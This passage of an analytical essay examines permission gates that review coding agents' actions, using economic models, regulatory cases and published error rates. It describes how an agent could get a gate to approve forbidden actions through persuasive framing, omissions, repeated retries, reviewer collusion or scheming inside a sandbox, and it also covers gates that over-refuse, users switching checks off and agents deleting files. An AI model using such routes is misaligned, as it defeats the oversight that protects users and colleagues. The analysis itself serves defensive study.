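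| The interpreter, with no information | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The interpreter, with its own evidence of which third of the scale is right | 0.009 | 0.009 |

With the small bias, delegating to the actor produces less than a third of the loss from listening to it and then deciding. With the large bias, delegating produces almost twice the loss from deciding in ignorance. Delegating and deciding in ignorance produce equal losses when *b* is about 0.29, the square root of 1/12. This agrees with Dessein's more general result that delegation is better than communication unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the uncertainty.

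The last row of the table changes the comparison by giving the interpreter evidence of its own. Suppose that after looking at this evidence, its best guess still has an average squared error of *v*. It then does better than the actor when:

***v* < *b*²**

If the interpreter's typical error is smaller than the actor's bias, the interpreter should make the decision. With *b* = 0.1, the squared error must be below *b*² = 0.01. Evidence that identifies the correct third of the scale is just enough, leaving a squared error of 0.009, while evidence that identifies only the correct half leaves 0.021. If the effort of gathering the evidence is equivalent to a loss of *c*, the condition becomes *v* + *c* < *b*². A quick lookup, such as checking a repository's visibility, is valuable because it can reduce *v* a great deal while adding little to *c*.

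Gates face a further difficulty because they can only approve or refuse what the actor proposes, while the interpreter in the table chooses the action. Dessein found that keeping a right of veto typically leaves the principal (here, the user) worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One explanation is that an actor that expects refusals will shape its proposals to pass, so they reveal less about what it knows. But Dessein's principal has no evidence beyond the proposal itself, so the result counts more against a gate that knows nothing about the environment than against one that can check it.

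### How well the model fits AI agents

In the model, the actor knows the right action, but real agents make mistakes. Anthropic lists honest mistakes as a separate threat, such as when an agent believes a shared branch belongs to it. If the actor's judgement has an average squared error of *s*, unrelated to its bias, the average loss from delegating is *b*² + *s*. This makes it easier for an interpreter to do better than delegation, especially when the uncertainty is about what the user wants and the interpreter has read the same messages.

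The bias is also unlikely to be constant. Suppose an agent has no bias in nine tasks out of ten and a bias of 0.4 in the tenth. Its average bias is 0.04, and a constant bias of that size would produce a loss of 0.0016. But the average loss from delegating to this agent is a tenth of 0.160, or 0.016, ten times as much. An interpreter that could identify the correct third of the scale would do better than this agent, even though the agent is usually unbiased. An agent that is normally reliable but occasionally falls under an attacker's control fits this pattern.

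Squared loss treats deleting too much and deleting too little as equally bad. In the branch case, the user can delete a leftover branch later but may not be able to restore a lost one. Since the actor is biased towards doing too much, a more realistic loss would favour the interpreter.

The interpreter in the model also knows the actor's bias and discounts its reports correctly, so on average it does no worse with a report than without one. A language model may not discount reports as well, which is one possible reason Anthropic's classifier did worse when it could read the agent's prose and the tool results. That would be a reason to withhold the actor's account from a language model, even though a perfect reasoner would want to read it.

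A coding agent can tell the interpreter where to find evidence for its claims. This puts it in a stronger position than the actor in the model, whose reports can't be verified. If the agent claims that a branch's changes are already in the main project, the interpreter can check with a single git command. The interpreter then doesn't have to search for the evidence or trust the agent's conclusion. OpenAI's reviewer could use its read-only checks in this way.

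None of the published error rates gives a value for *b* or *v*. They count wrong verdicts, but the model depends on how far the actor would have gone beyond the user's wishes and how closely the interpreter can estimate those wishes. The model therefore can't establish that a particular gate is worthwhile, but it does show that an interpreter that knows much less than the actor can still be the better judge if the actor's bias is large enough.

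### A legal case about who knows the rules better

American workplace safety law contains a similar split. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives the Secretary of Labor the power to write and enforce safety standards, but a separate body, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, decides disputes over alleged violations.

In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the Secretary and the Commission disagreed about what a standard meant. An inspector had found that a steel company, CF&I, had given 28 workers loose-fitting respirators, which exposed some of them to excessive coke-oven fumes. The Secretary cited the company under a provision that required a respiratory protection programme. The Commission held that this provision only required the company to train workers to use respirators, and that another provision required a proper fit. A court of appeals found the wording ambiguous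 and deferred to the Commission. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed and held that courts should defer to the Secretary's interpretation if it is reasonable.

The Court reasoned in part that the Secretary had written the standards and so was better placed than the Commission to reconstruct their purpose. Enforcing the standards also showed the Secretary many more regulatory problems than the Commission saw, since the Commission heard only cases in which an employer contested a citation. The Court added that Congress had wanted one official to be accountable for how the Act was carried out. It recognised the risk of biased interpretations, but thought the Commission could guard against them by finding the facts and checking that the Secretary's interpretation was reasonable.

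The case supports the objection that a separate interpreter may understand a rule less well because it sees only the disputes that reach it. Auto mode's classifier is similar, since it never sees most actions. But the reasons for preferring the Secretary don't apply easily to a coding agent, which didn't write the rules and sees only one user's work in any one session. The company that writes the policy and sees problems across many sessions is closer to the Secretary. The agent is in some ways closer to CF&I, because the rules constrain its conduct, and the Court was not choosing between the Commission's interpretation and CF&I's.

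The Court narrowed this kind of deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). Judges may now defer only if the rule remains genuinely ambiguous after they have tried every ordinary method of interpretation. The agency's interpretation must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect considered judgement, not just a convenient position in litigation. The Secretary can still prevail over the Commission after *Kisor*, but only if the Secretary's greater experience bears on the question in dispute. By the same reasoning, a gate could give weight to what an agent has learned about which branches are obsolete, once it has checked, without deferring to the agent on whether "clean up" authorises their deletion.

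## Why would an interpreter that pays nothing for refusing refuse too much?

When it is unclear whether an instruction such as "clean up old branches" covers the shared server, an interpreter may wrongly block the deletion or wrongly allow it. The objection is that the interpreter is penalized only for wrongly allowing actions and gets no credit for finished tasks, so it will refuse whenever there is any doubt.

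### How sure should a gate be before it blocks?

Let *p* be the probability that an action breaks the rule, *H* the harm if a forbidden action runs, and *B* the benefit if a permitted one does. Allowing the action is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH* on average, and blocking it is worth nothing. Blocking is therefore better when:

***p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)**

If *B* is 1 and *H* is 99, the threshold is 1%. A gate should then block an action with a 2% chance of breaking the rule, even though 98 out of 100 such blocks would be false. A large number of false blocks therefore doesn't by itself show that the gate is too restrictive, because that depends on what the blocked actions were worth.

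An interpreter that counts all of the harm but only a share *s* of the benefit blocks an action when *p* exceeds *sB* ÷ (*sB* + *H*). With *s* = 0.1, the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the interpreter wrongly blocks actions whose risk lies between those two figures. For example, it blocks an action with a 0.5% chance of breaking the rule, even though that action is worth 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5 on average, half the value of an action that is certainly permitted. With *s* = 0, it blocks every action that carries any risk.

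The argument assumes that the interpreter counts the harm in full. If it counts only a share *t* of the harm, the threshold becomes *sB* ÷ (*sB* + *tH*), and *s* and *t* cancel out when they are equal. If it counts all of the benefit but only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises to about 9% and it approves too much. An interpreter that loses nothing by refusing will refuse too much only if it loses something from a bad approval.

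### Officials and the errors that come to light

Drug regulators are the standard example of a gatekeeper that refuses too much. Critics argue that a regulator is blamed for approving a harmful drug, while the patients who would have benefited from a rejected drug never find out. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the American approval standard with the trial design that would minimise expected harm. They used data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from approving a drug that doesn't work and from rejecting one that does.

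A conventional trial gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. (This differs from *p*, the chance that a particular drug is useless.) The best figure for pancreatic cancer was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the usual standard is far too strict. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard is too loose. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, also gives 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. All of these figures depend on estimates of the consequences for patients' health.

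The pattern looks more like one convention applied to every disease than a general leaning towards refusal, which would make the regulator too strict everywhere. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that trial designers took the usual figures from other industries, especially manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product has quite different consequences. They also find that current standards put more weight on avoiding wrongful approvals than wrongful rejections, so the critics are partly right. The FDA's new guidance on Bayesian trials still lists calibration to the conventional error rate as its first approach to design, according to *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. A gate that used one threshold for both a scratch database and a production database would make the same mistake.

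Other officials have reason to approve too much. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models an official who decides whether a client should get a benefit, such as a visa, a medical procedure or release without arrest. The client knows whether the decision is right. Clients who are wrongly refused complain, which makes an investigation more likely, while those who wrongly get the benefit keep quiet. The official loses pay if an investigation finds a mistake.

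Suppose the official believes with probability *q* that the client doesn't qualify. Superiors investigate a share *c* of complaints and a share *n* of the approvals nobody complains about. Refusing leads to a penalty with probability (1 − *q*)*c*, and approving leads to one with probability *qn*. The official will refuse only if:

***q* ≥ *c* ÷ (*c* + *n*)**

If superiors investigate 90% of complaints and 10% of approvals that draw no complaint, an official must be 90% sure that a client doesn't qualify before refusing. An official who is 80% sure will approve, although the two errors do equal damage in Prendergast's model and anything above 50% should be enough to refuse. Prendergast's real-world example is a press report that American tax investigations fell sharply after oversight of the tax authority increased.

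The formula also shows what the superiors can do about this. They can ignore some legitimate complaints, which lowers *c*, or investigate more of the approvals nobody complained about, which raises *n*. They can also give the official more time to become surer, which raises *q*. Prendergast concludes that unresponsiveness, needless checking and delay can be an organisation's best available response to one-sided complaints.

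Drug regulators and Prendergast's officials may be biased in opposite directions, but in both cases the bias depends on which errors other people notice. A user notices a false block quickly, because the work stops or changes course, but may never notice that the agent sent a password to an outside server. If developers adjust a gate mainly in response to users' complaints, it will drift towards approval, and if they adjust it in response to incident reports, it will drift towards refusal.

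People who review an agent's actions themselves are under pressure to approve them, because each refusal delays their own work. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. But the gap is very large, and suggests that replacing a tired human with a separate interpreter can correct a bias towards approval.

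### What takes the place of self-interest in a model

A language model serving as a gate has no salary or career to protect. Its threshold depends on the wording of its prompt, the examples in its training data and the metric its developers use to tune it. Any of these can have the same effect as a small *s*.

The wording of its instructions alone can make a model refuse much more often. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a chat model with no defences refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. One of the defences tested, an added prompt that primed the model to refuse, raised this to 39%. The harmless prompts asked for answers, not actions by an agent, but auto mode's fast check is similarly instructed to "err on the side of blocking".

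Training data can make a classifier respond to signs of danger that don't apply to the action it is judging. *Parallax* (2026) describes a gate of the same name and tests it on 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files, installing packages and sending email. The strictest configuration blocked 18 of them. A classifier trained to spot malicious instructions in text made 14 of those blocks, and labelled ordinary file and email operations as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. A model that lacked the agent's context made the other four. The default configuration skips the classifier for the kinds of action it tends to misjudge, and blocked none of the 50, though with a sample that small the true false-block rate could still be several per cent.

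*StepGuard* reports a manual review of its guard's 307 false alarms. In 43.6% of them, the agent had used a sensitive tool for a harmless purpose, and in another 25.7%, it had encountered something suspicious and handled it safely. The training method is meant to balance safety against usefulness, so it reduces this kind of error without eliminating it.

The choice of measure matters because a gate that blocks everything catches every dangerous action. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for OpenAI's code reviewer, a model that comments on proposed software changes. When OpenAI trains a model to write code, it wants automated checks that catch as many errors as possible, and accepts that they will raise false alarms. A reviewer for working programmers has to avoid false alarms. A developer who used a training check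 unchanged as a gate would therefore get too many refusals, without anyone intending it.

### How often do deployed gates get it wrong?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for their gates, each from its own tests.

| Gate | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, fast check alone | 8.5% (10,000 real tool calls) | 6.6% (52 real overreaching actions) |
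| Auto mode, both checks | 0.4% (same calls) | 17% (same actions) |
| Auto-review | 0.9% (real requests that users had approved) | 9.7% (synthetic overreaching actions) |

The 17% miss rate represents nine misses out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged repeated runs. The company also generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, and on these the miss rate rose from 1.8% with the fast check alone to 5.7% with both checks.

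Whether the second check is an improvement depends on how common forbidden actions are. If one in 1,000 reviewed actions were forbidden, the second check would prevent about 8,100 false blocks and add about ten misses over 100,000 actions. That trade is worthwhile if a miss does less than about 780 times as much damage as a false block, as in the example with *H* = 99. If one in 100 were forbidden, that threshold would fall to about 77, and the fast check alone would be better in that example. Anthropic doesn't report what share of reviewed actions are forbidden.

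For Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with approvals users had already given. Since users approve nearly everything, some of the 0.9% may be correct refusals of actions the user should have stopped. OpenAI doesn't give the number of synthetic cases behind the 9.7%. Auto mode was tested on real overreaching actions and Auto-review on invented ones, so the table can't show which product is better.

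An independent test suggests that auto mode's main fault is approving too much. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave it tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised, and found a miss rate far above 17%. That isn't an estimate for ordinary use, but a gate that leaned strongly towards refusal would have blocked most of these actions. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that most of the misses it examined came from treating a vague instruction as consent.

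Even a low rate of false blocks adds up over a long session. At 0.4%, the chance of at least one false block in 500 reviewed actions is:

**1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ = 86.5%**

The average would be two. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied only 0.07% of all actions, a total that includes actions it never reviewed. That rate gives about a 30% chance of at least one denial in 500 actions. Both calculations treat the errors as independent, but they probably cluster, because an interpreter that misunderstands a project will keep making the same mistake. Some sessions would then have many false blocks and others none. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode as its default, about 10% of sessions include a denial, whether correct or not.

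Adding layers of protection also increases false blocks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 56% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one of six defences, while the strictest defence alone refused 39%.

### Gates that apply a policy correctly and still stop the work

The most extreme figure comes from tests of LeanGuard, a fixed program that checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It allows a call only if a rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and the program can check these conditions without an error. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran agents on simulated applications for travel, finance, customer service and other work. In 1,419 of 1,862 harmless episodes (76.2%), the agent made a call that LeanGuard would stop. On a larger set that included medical tasks,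 agents completed 53.1% of harmless tasks without LeanGuard and 12.5% with it.

Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them, though many of the tasks required a booking, a trade or an email, so these aren't false blocks in the sense used so far. They traced the 1,918 harmless cases that agents solved without the gate but failed with it. LeanGuard had blocked the agent from registering a patient in 992 of them, and from making some other change it had no permission to make in another 810. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, the success rate stayed at about 75%, and direct attacks on the agent fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

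LeanGuard therefore interpreted its policy correctly, but the policy was too narrow for the work. For a second set of tasks, from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the researchers wrote rules to match each domain's own policy. Agents completed 70.9% of these tasks with the gate and an explanation of each refusal, compared with 72.7% without the gate, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving LeanGuard a larger share of the benefit would have changed nothing in either test, because it doesn't weigh costs, which is the job of the people who write the permissions.

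They also decide what happens when the gate can't reach a verdict. LeanGuard refuses in that case, and across harmless and hostile episodes it stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do. Nearly half were general shell commands, which coding agents use constantly. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a system that does the opposite. If one of its checks crashes, it records the error and lets the action run, so that faults in the gate don't cause false blocks. A crash can then let a forbidden action through, and accepting that risk makes much more sense for rules about airline rebooking than for deleting a shared branch.

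A program can also refuse too much because it can't recognise that the user has given permission. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), 15 of 22 runs with false alarms involved a recipient whom the user had authorised in ordinary prose, but the program's list of approved recipients didn't reflect that authorisation. The other seven came from ambiguous rules. One rule required the agent to read a file before sharing it outside the company, and the program raised an alarm when a user had chosen a file by name and asked the agent to send it. A language model could have recognised the authorisation in both kinds of case, so removing the model's judgement doesn't stop a system from refusing too much.

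### What happens after a refusal

The threshold formula assumes that a false block destroys an action's whole benefit, but the agent can often still get most of it. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested a guard that checks an agent's actions against a written policy, in 1,242 harmless episodes. The guard blocked 322 authorised calls. In 175 cases the agent then completed a missing step, such as asking the user to confirm, and the guard let the call through. The guard never approved the other 147 calls, which occurred in 101 episodes, and 100 of those episodes failed.

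If a false block only forces a retry that loses a tenth of *B*, the correct threshold in the earlier example is about 0.1% instead of 1%. An interpreter that counts only a tenth of the benefit would set the same threshold. That strict threshold can therefore be reasonable when the agent has another workable route after a refusal. Anthropic relies on this argument when it says that a false block leads to a single retry and that the agent usually finds another way.

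Explaining a refusal helps the agent meet the missing requirement. On τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the violated rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. Agents repeated the same call after 22% of explained refusals, compared with 30% of bare ones. They eventually met the missing requirement for 48 of 526 refused actions with an explanation, compared with 34 of 620 without one. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which may be due to chance. The recovery rates are low partly because the agent should never have attempted many of the refused actions, and partly because the models were small.

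The interpreter could also propose a permitted version of the action. Sankar and colleagues replayed the refusals afterwards and found that 252 of them depended on a detail of the call. A search program found a permitted edit for 88 of these, typically in two milliseconds. Most of the edits changed a refund's destination to the customer's original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, so whether they would help is unknown.

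Some systems add an appeal to a person. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the agent gets feedback and a limited number of retries, after which the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends the full history to a human. *Sapien* (2026), by contrast, describes a system that returns refusals only to the agent, on the grounds that asking the user shifts the burden of enforcement back to them. This avoids interrupting the user, but if the policy itself is wrong, the agent can't correct it by trying again.

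Appeals are one-sided, like the complaints Prendergast describes, because nobody appeals against an approval. *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002) argues that feedback from clients improves decisions when clients want roughly what the organisation wants, and can make them worse when they don't. A user who appeals against a block on deleting their own branches will bear the loss if the appeal is mistaken, but if the branches belong to a colleague, the colleague will bear it. Developers who learn from appeals should therefore also inspect a sample of approved actions, especially those that could harm someone other than the user.

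They can also put a price on each false block when they tune the gate. For its code reviewer, OpenAI wants comments that maximise:

**P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

Suppose a correct warning prevents a loss of 99, a false alarm causes a loss of 1, and checking causes none. The reviewer should then comment when the probability of a real problem exceeds 1%, the same threshold as before. If a person has to check every warning, and each check adds a loss of 1, the threshold doubles to 2%. Trębacz and colleagues say they accepted detecting somewhat fewer errors in return for fewer false alarms. Their reviewer only gives advice, but a gate that stops irreversible actions should use a much larger figure for the loss prevented. Developers have to choose that figure themselves before they can use the formula.

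### When users switch the checks off

OpenAI cares about false alarms because people bypass a check that raises too many of them. In Codex, users who got tired of approving commands switched to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox, or wrote rules that allowed every command beginning with "python". Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had such a rule. One user's settings permanently allowed a command that launches a second copy of Codex with its protections off.

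Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and about 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. About 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a nearly equivalent rule.

These users were mostly reacting to permission prompts, which stopped them far more often than a classifier's false blocks would. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, and Anthropic hasn't published a later figure, so the effect of false blocks alone is unknown. Users can still turn on the bypass with a single option at launch, though the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a project's settings file can't turn it on.

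A stricter gate can let more harm through if its refusals lead people to bypass it. Suppose Anthropic used only the fast check, which misses 6.6% of overreaching actions, instead of both checks, which miss 17%. In a session without a gate, every such action runs. If the extra refusals drove just over 11% of sessions into bypass mode, and nobody bypassed the two-check gate, the stricter gate would let more overreaching actions run overall. Anthropic therefore has a reason to count false blocks even if they have no consequences for the model that makes them.

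Bypassing safeguards can cause serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that its GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full access and were running without the sandbox or Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent would try to set up a temporary directory and delete the user's home directory by mistake. Codex's standard sandbox would have stopped that command, because a home directory normally lies outside the project folder.

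## Can the interpreter be captured?

An interpreter is captured if its readings of the rules have come to serve a party that the rules are meant to constrain, such as the agent, a user who finds the rules inconvenient, or the company that sells the agent. An interpreter that approves the deletion of shared branches is not necessarily captured, because it may only have misjudged what "clean up" covers.

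A single wrong approval doesn't show whether the interpreter was captured or made an honest error. An honest error doesn't depend on who benefits, whereas a captured interpreter's reading changes as the interested party applies more influence. Developers could test for capture by showing the interpreter the same command with and without the agent's argument for it. If the argument adds no facts but still changes the verdict, the agent has some influence over the interpreter. Errors that lean towards approval don't prove capture. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined favoured the agent, but its classifier wasn't shown the agent's arguments. An actor and an interpreter that share training may also share a blind spot, which can bias verdicts without either influencing the other.

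A programmer can relax a rule that protects only their own files without capturing the interpreter. Relaxing the rule about shared branches is different because it removes a protection from colleagues who never agreed to the change.

### Regulators that serve the regulated

The best-known theory of capture comes from economics. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products, and price controls. Stigler thought that industries usually prefer barriers over cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share.

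In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, he found higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the railways' average haul was longer (trucks competed mainly over short distances) and where more of the roads had a good surface. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors explained about half of the variation between states. The limits therefore reflected the interests of farmers and railways, but also a public interest in protecting the roads.

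Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups in which each member has little at stake. Stigler used this idea to explain why producers beat consumers, according to the economics site ProMarket (2021). Something similar could happen with a coding agent. Customers who keep running into blocks know which product is responsible and can ask its maker to loosen the policy. The people whose branches, data or servers the policy protects are scattered, and many don't know the policy exists.

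Stigler overstated his thesis. Another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming as the first of his article's five core weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman accepts a weaker version of the thesis, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Rules that do some good on balance can still favour established firms. For example, the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective burdens small innovators most. By the same reasoning, a gate can stop many harmful actions and still favour its maker's customers in doubtful cases.

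### A supervisor who hides what it finds

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models capture inside an organisation with three tiers. A *principal* wants work done but can't observe it, an *agent* does the work, and a *supervisor* watches the agent and reports to the principal.

The work may be easy or hard, and the agent always knows which. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of which it is and otherwise learns nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide proof by reporting that it found nothing. When the work is easy and the principal doesn't know this, the agent is paid as if the work were hard but makes little effort. The agent therefore profits from the supervisor's silence and can offer to share the gain.

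Let *R* be the agent's gain from silence. Secret payments are awkward and risky, so suppose that only a share *k* of whatever the agent gives up is of any value to the supervisor. The best possible offer is then worth *kR*, and the principal can prevent collusion by paying the supervisor a reward *w* for proof, where:

***w* > *k* × *R***

If silence is worth 100 to the agent and *k* is 0.6, the reward must exceed 60. The principal can also reduce *R* by making less of the agent's pay depend on the supervisor's report, or reduce *k* by making side payments harder.

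The reward is safe to offer in this model because the supervisor can't invent evidence. If a gate earned a reward for every block and nobody confirmed the violations, it would do best by blocking everything, so any reward has to depend on violations that someone else can verify.

In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added a different bargain, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. They found that the principal can ignore this possibility if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. In agent systems, a broad rule that lets a class of commands skip review has the same effect as that payment, even though the interpreter's rulings on the actions it sees remain honest.

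### What could bribe a model?

A language model has no bank account, so the closest thing to a bribe is the score that developers use to train or select it. Suppose that wrongly approving an action raises this score by *g*, because the task gets finished and the user is pleased. Developers later discover a fraction *d* of such approvals and deduct *m* for each. Training then discourages wrongful approval only if:

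***d* × *m* > *g***

If developers discover one wrongful approval in ten, the deduction from the training score must be more than ten times the gain from a wrongful approval. This is Tirole's condition with the training score in place of money. The condition is also a reason not to train an interpreter on whether the actor's tasks succeed, because that would give both models the same interest in approval.

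After training, the actor has no way to reward the interpreter, and it doesn't need one because it can change the verdict by changing what the interpreter reads. An interpreter would also need no reward to favor the actor if it had acquired aims of its own that the actor shared. Trębacz and colleagues warn that developers should not treat Auto-review as protection against a model that schemes, since such a model could submit a request that looks harmless or act inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed.

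### Five routes to a favourable reading

An actor can capture the interpreter most directly through persuasive framing, such as describing its action as routine. Anthropic guards against this by hiding the actor's prose from the classifier. OpenAI's reviewer reads a condensed transcript, so OpenAI depends more on the reviewer's ability to resist persuasion. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer stopped 99.3% of synthetic cases in which planted text tried to make the agent run outside code, leak secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the tests included destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly let those cases through because they weren't serious enough, and researchers often agreed. Human and automated testers still found cases in which they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI does not expect a system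 of this kind ever to give firm guarantees.

An actor can also mislead with true statements, by leaving things out. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. A gate has the formal authority to refuse the branch deletion, but if all its information about the branches comes from the actor, much of the real authority stays with the actor. Independent lookups, such as the repository facts that Anthropic later gave its classifier, return some of it to the gate. The gate can also treat omissions as evidence. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that if an informed party can prove what it knows, and the decision-maker assumes the worst about anything left unproved, the informed party does best to reveal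 everything. The gate could therefore treat any branch as in use until the actor points to a record showing that the main project contains its changes. Where no such record exists, this rule would block some harmless deletions.

Repeated requests work even when the actor has no argument and hides nothing. If each independent try has a 5% chance of wrongful approval, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is:

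**1 − 0.95ⁿ**

If the interpreter has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each independent try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% after three tries and 64% after twenty. To keep that chance at 5% over twenty tries, the interpreter would have to wrongly approve only about 0.26% of tries. At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, at least one of three independent tries would succeed 43% of the time.

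In practice, the results of repeated tries are correlated. An interpreter that has correctly understood why a deletion is forbidden will probably refuse the same command again, and one that has misunderstood will probably approve it the first time. At the extreme, if 5% of forbidden actions always pass and the rest never do, twenty tries at the same action are no more likely to succeed than one. An agent that changes its request after each refusal falls somewhere between this extreme and independent tries, because each new version gives the interpreter another chance to make a mistake.

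Both companies limit the number of refusals for this reason, in auto mode to three in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic describes its limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing for an outcome the user wouldn't want, and OpenAI adopted its own partly to discourage the agent from gaming the reviewer. Honest agents should rarely reach these limits. At auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4%, three independent false blocks in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three actions, and twenty in a session would take about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. False blocks tend to cluster, so the true rates are higher, but three refusals in a row still suggest that the agent is pushing or that the interpreter has misunderstood the project, and a person should review either case. The limit of three is more useful because a limit of twenty gives an agent many more tries. Either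 limit protects little if the count restarts when the work passes to another agent.

Agents that approve one another's actions can influence each other with favours instead of bribes. If its training rewards finished tasks, an agent that will need an approval tomorrow has a reason to grant one today. Agents may also defer to each other. Suppose two reviewers must both approve an action, and each wrongly approves 5% of the time. If they judge independently, both will be wrong in 0.25% of cases, but if one always copies the other, the figure is still 5%. Developers can reduce this risk by using reviewers that never submit requests of their own, by hiding each reviewer's verdict from the other, and by requiring every permission to trace back to a person, as Claude Code's check does at the handoff to a subagent. Neither Anthropic's published error rates nor OpenAI's cover agents that review each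 other, so the size of this risk is unknown.

Stigler's theory best fits pressure from whoever configures or tunes the interpreter. A customer can edit the policy, and a developer can move the threshold, change the training data or replace the model. The measures OpenAI lists for monitoring live use all track friction: how often the agent asks, how often the reviewer refuses, how much delay is added, how often users override a refusal, and which commands the reviewer often flags. It looks for dangerous approvals in separate testing campaigns. If the friction figures arrive every day and the campaigns run only occasionally, the policy may drift towards approval without anyone choosing that.

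A looser policy isn't proof of capture. Anthropic's decision to let auto mode push code to a project's main branch may have corrected a rule that was too strict for how people work, or it may have satisfied customers to the detriment of their colleagues. Useful defences make such changes visible and require a reason for them. Developers can record every change to the policy, rerun a fixed set of dangerous cases after each one, and give the people a rule protects a say in whether to relax it. They can also keep some rules out of the control of those they constrain, as auto mode does with its hard denials. Its original block rules also covered attempts by an agent to change its own permission settings.

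### A robot with its ethics reversed

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) used two small humanoid robots to show how much it matters who controls a separate interpreter. One robot stood in for a human who had to choose between two buttons, one carrying a reward and the other a penalty. The second robot knew which was which. About once a second, its "ethical layer", a component separate from its ordinary controller, predicted the results of five possible actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button.

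The layer scored each predicted result by how far the human would end up from the wrong button. Under the published formula, a human standing at the wrong button scores about 0.08 and a human one metre away from it scores almost 1. If the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2, the layer imposed the action with the highest score. When the human walked towards the wrong button, the robot waved and pointed to the right one.

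Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code. When the layer used the robot's own distance from the wrong button instead of the human's, the robot went for the reward itself and ignored the human. When they put a minus sign in front of the human's score, the robot did not intervene if the human was heading for the wrong button, and it directed the human away from the right one. All three versions used the same prediction machinery.

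They describe three ways this could happen outside a laboratory. A manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits customers, a user or technician could choose bad settings, or an attacker could change the rules, perhaps for a whole fleet of driverless cars. They argue that gathering a robot's ethics into a few rules makes it "uniquely vulnerable" to attack. The experiment doesn't test this claim, because the researchers edited their own code and nobody tried to break in.

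Vanderelst and Winfield changed their conclusion although the experiments stayed the same. In an earlier version of the paper (2016), they still favoured ethical robots, with legislation to prevent misuse. By 2018 they gave more weight to the risk of hacking and had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. Winfield confirmed the change of mind in a Robohub post, *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018).

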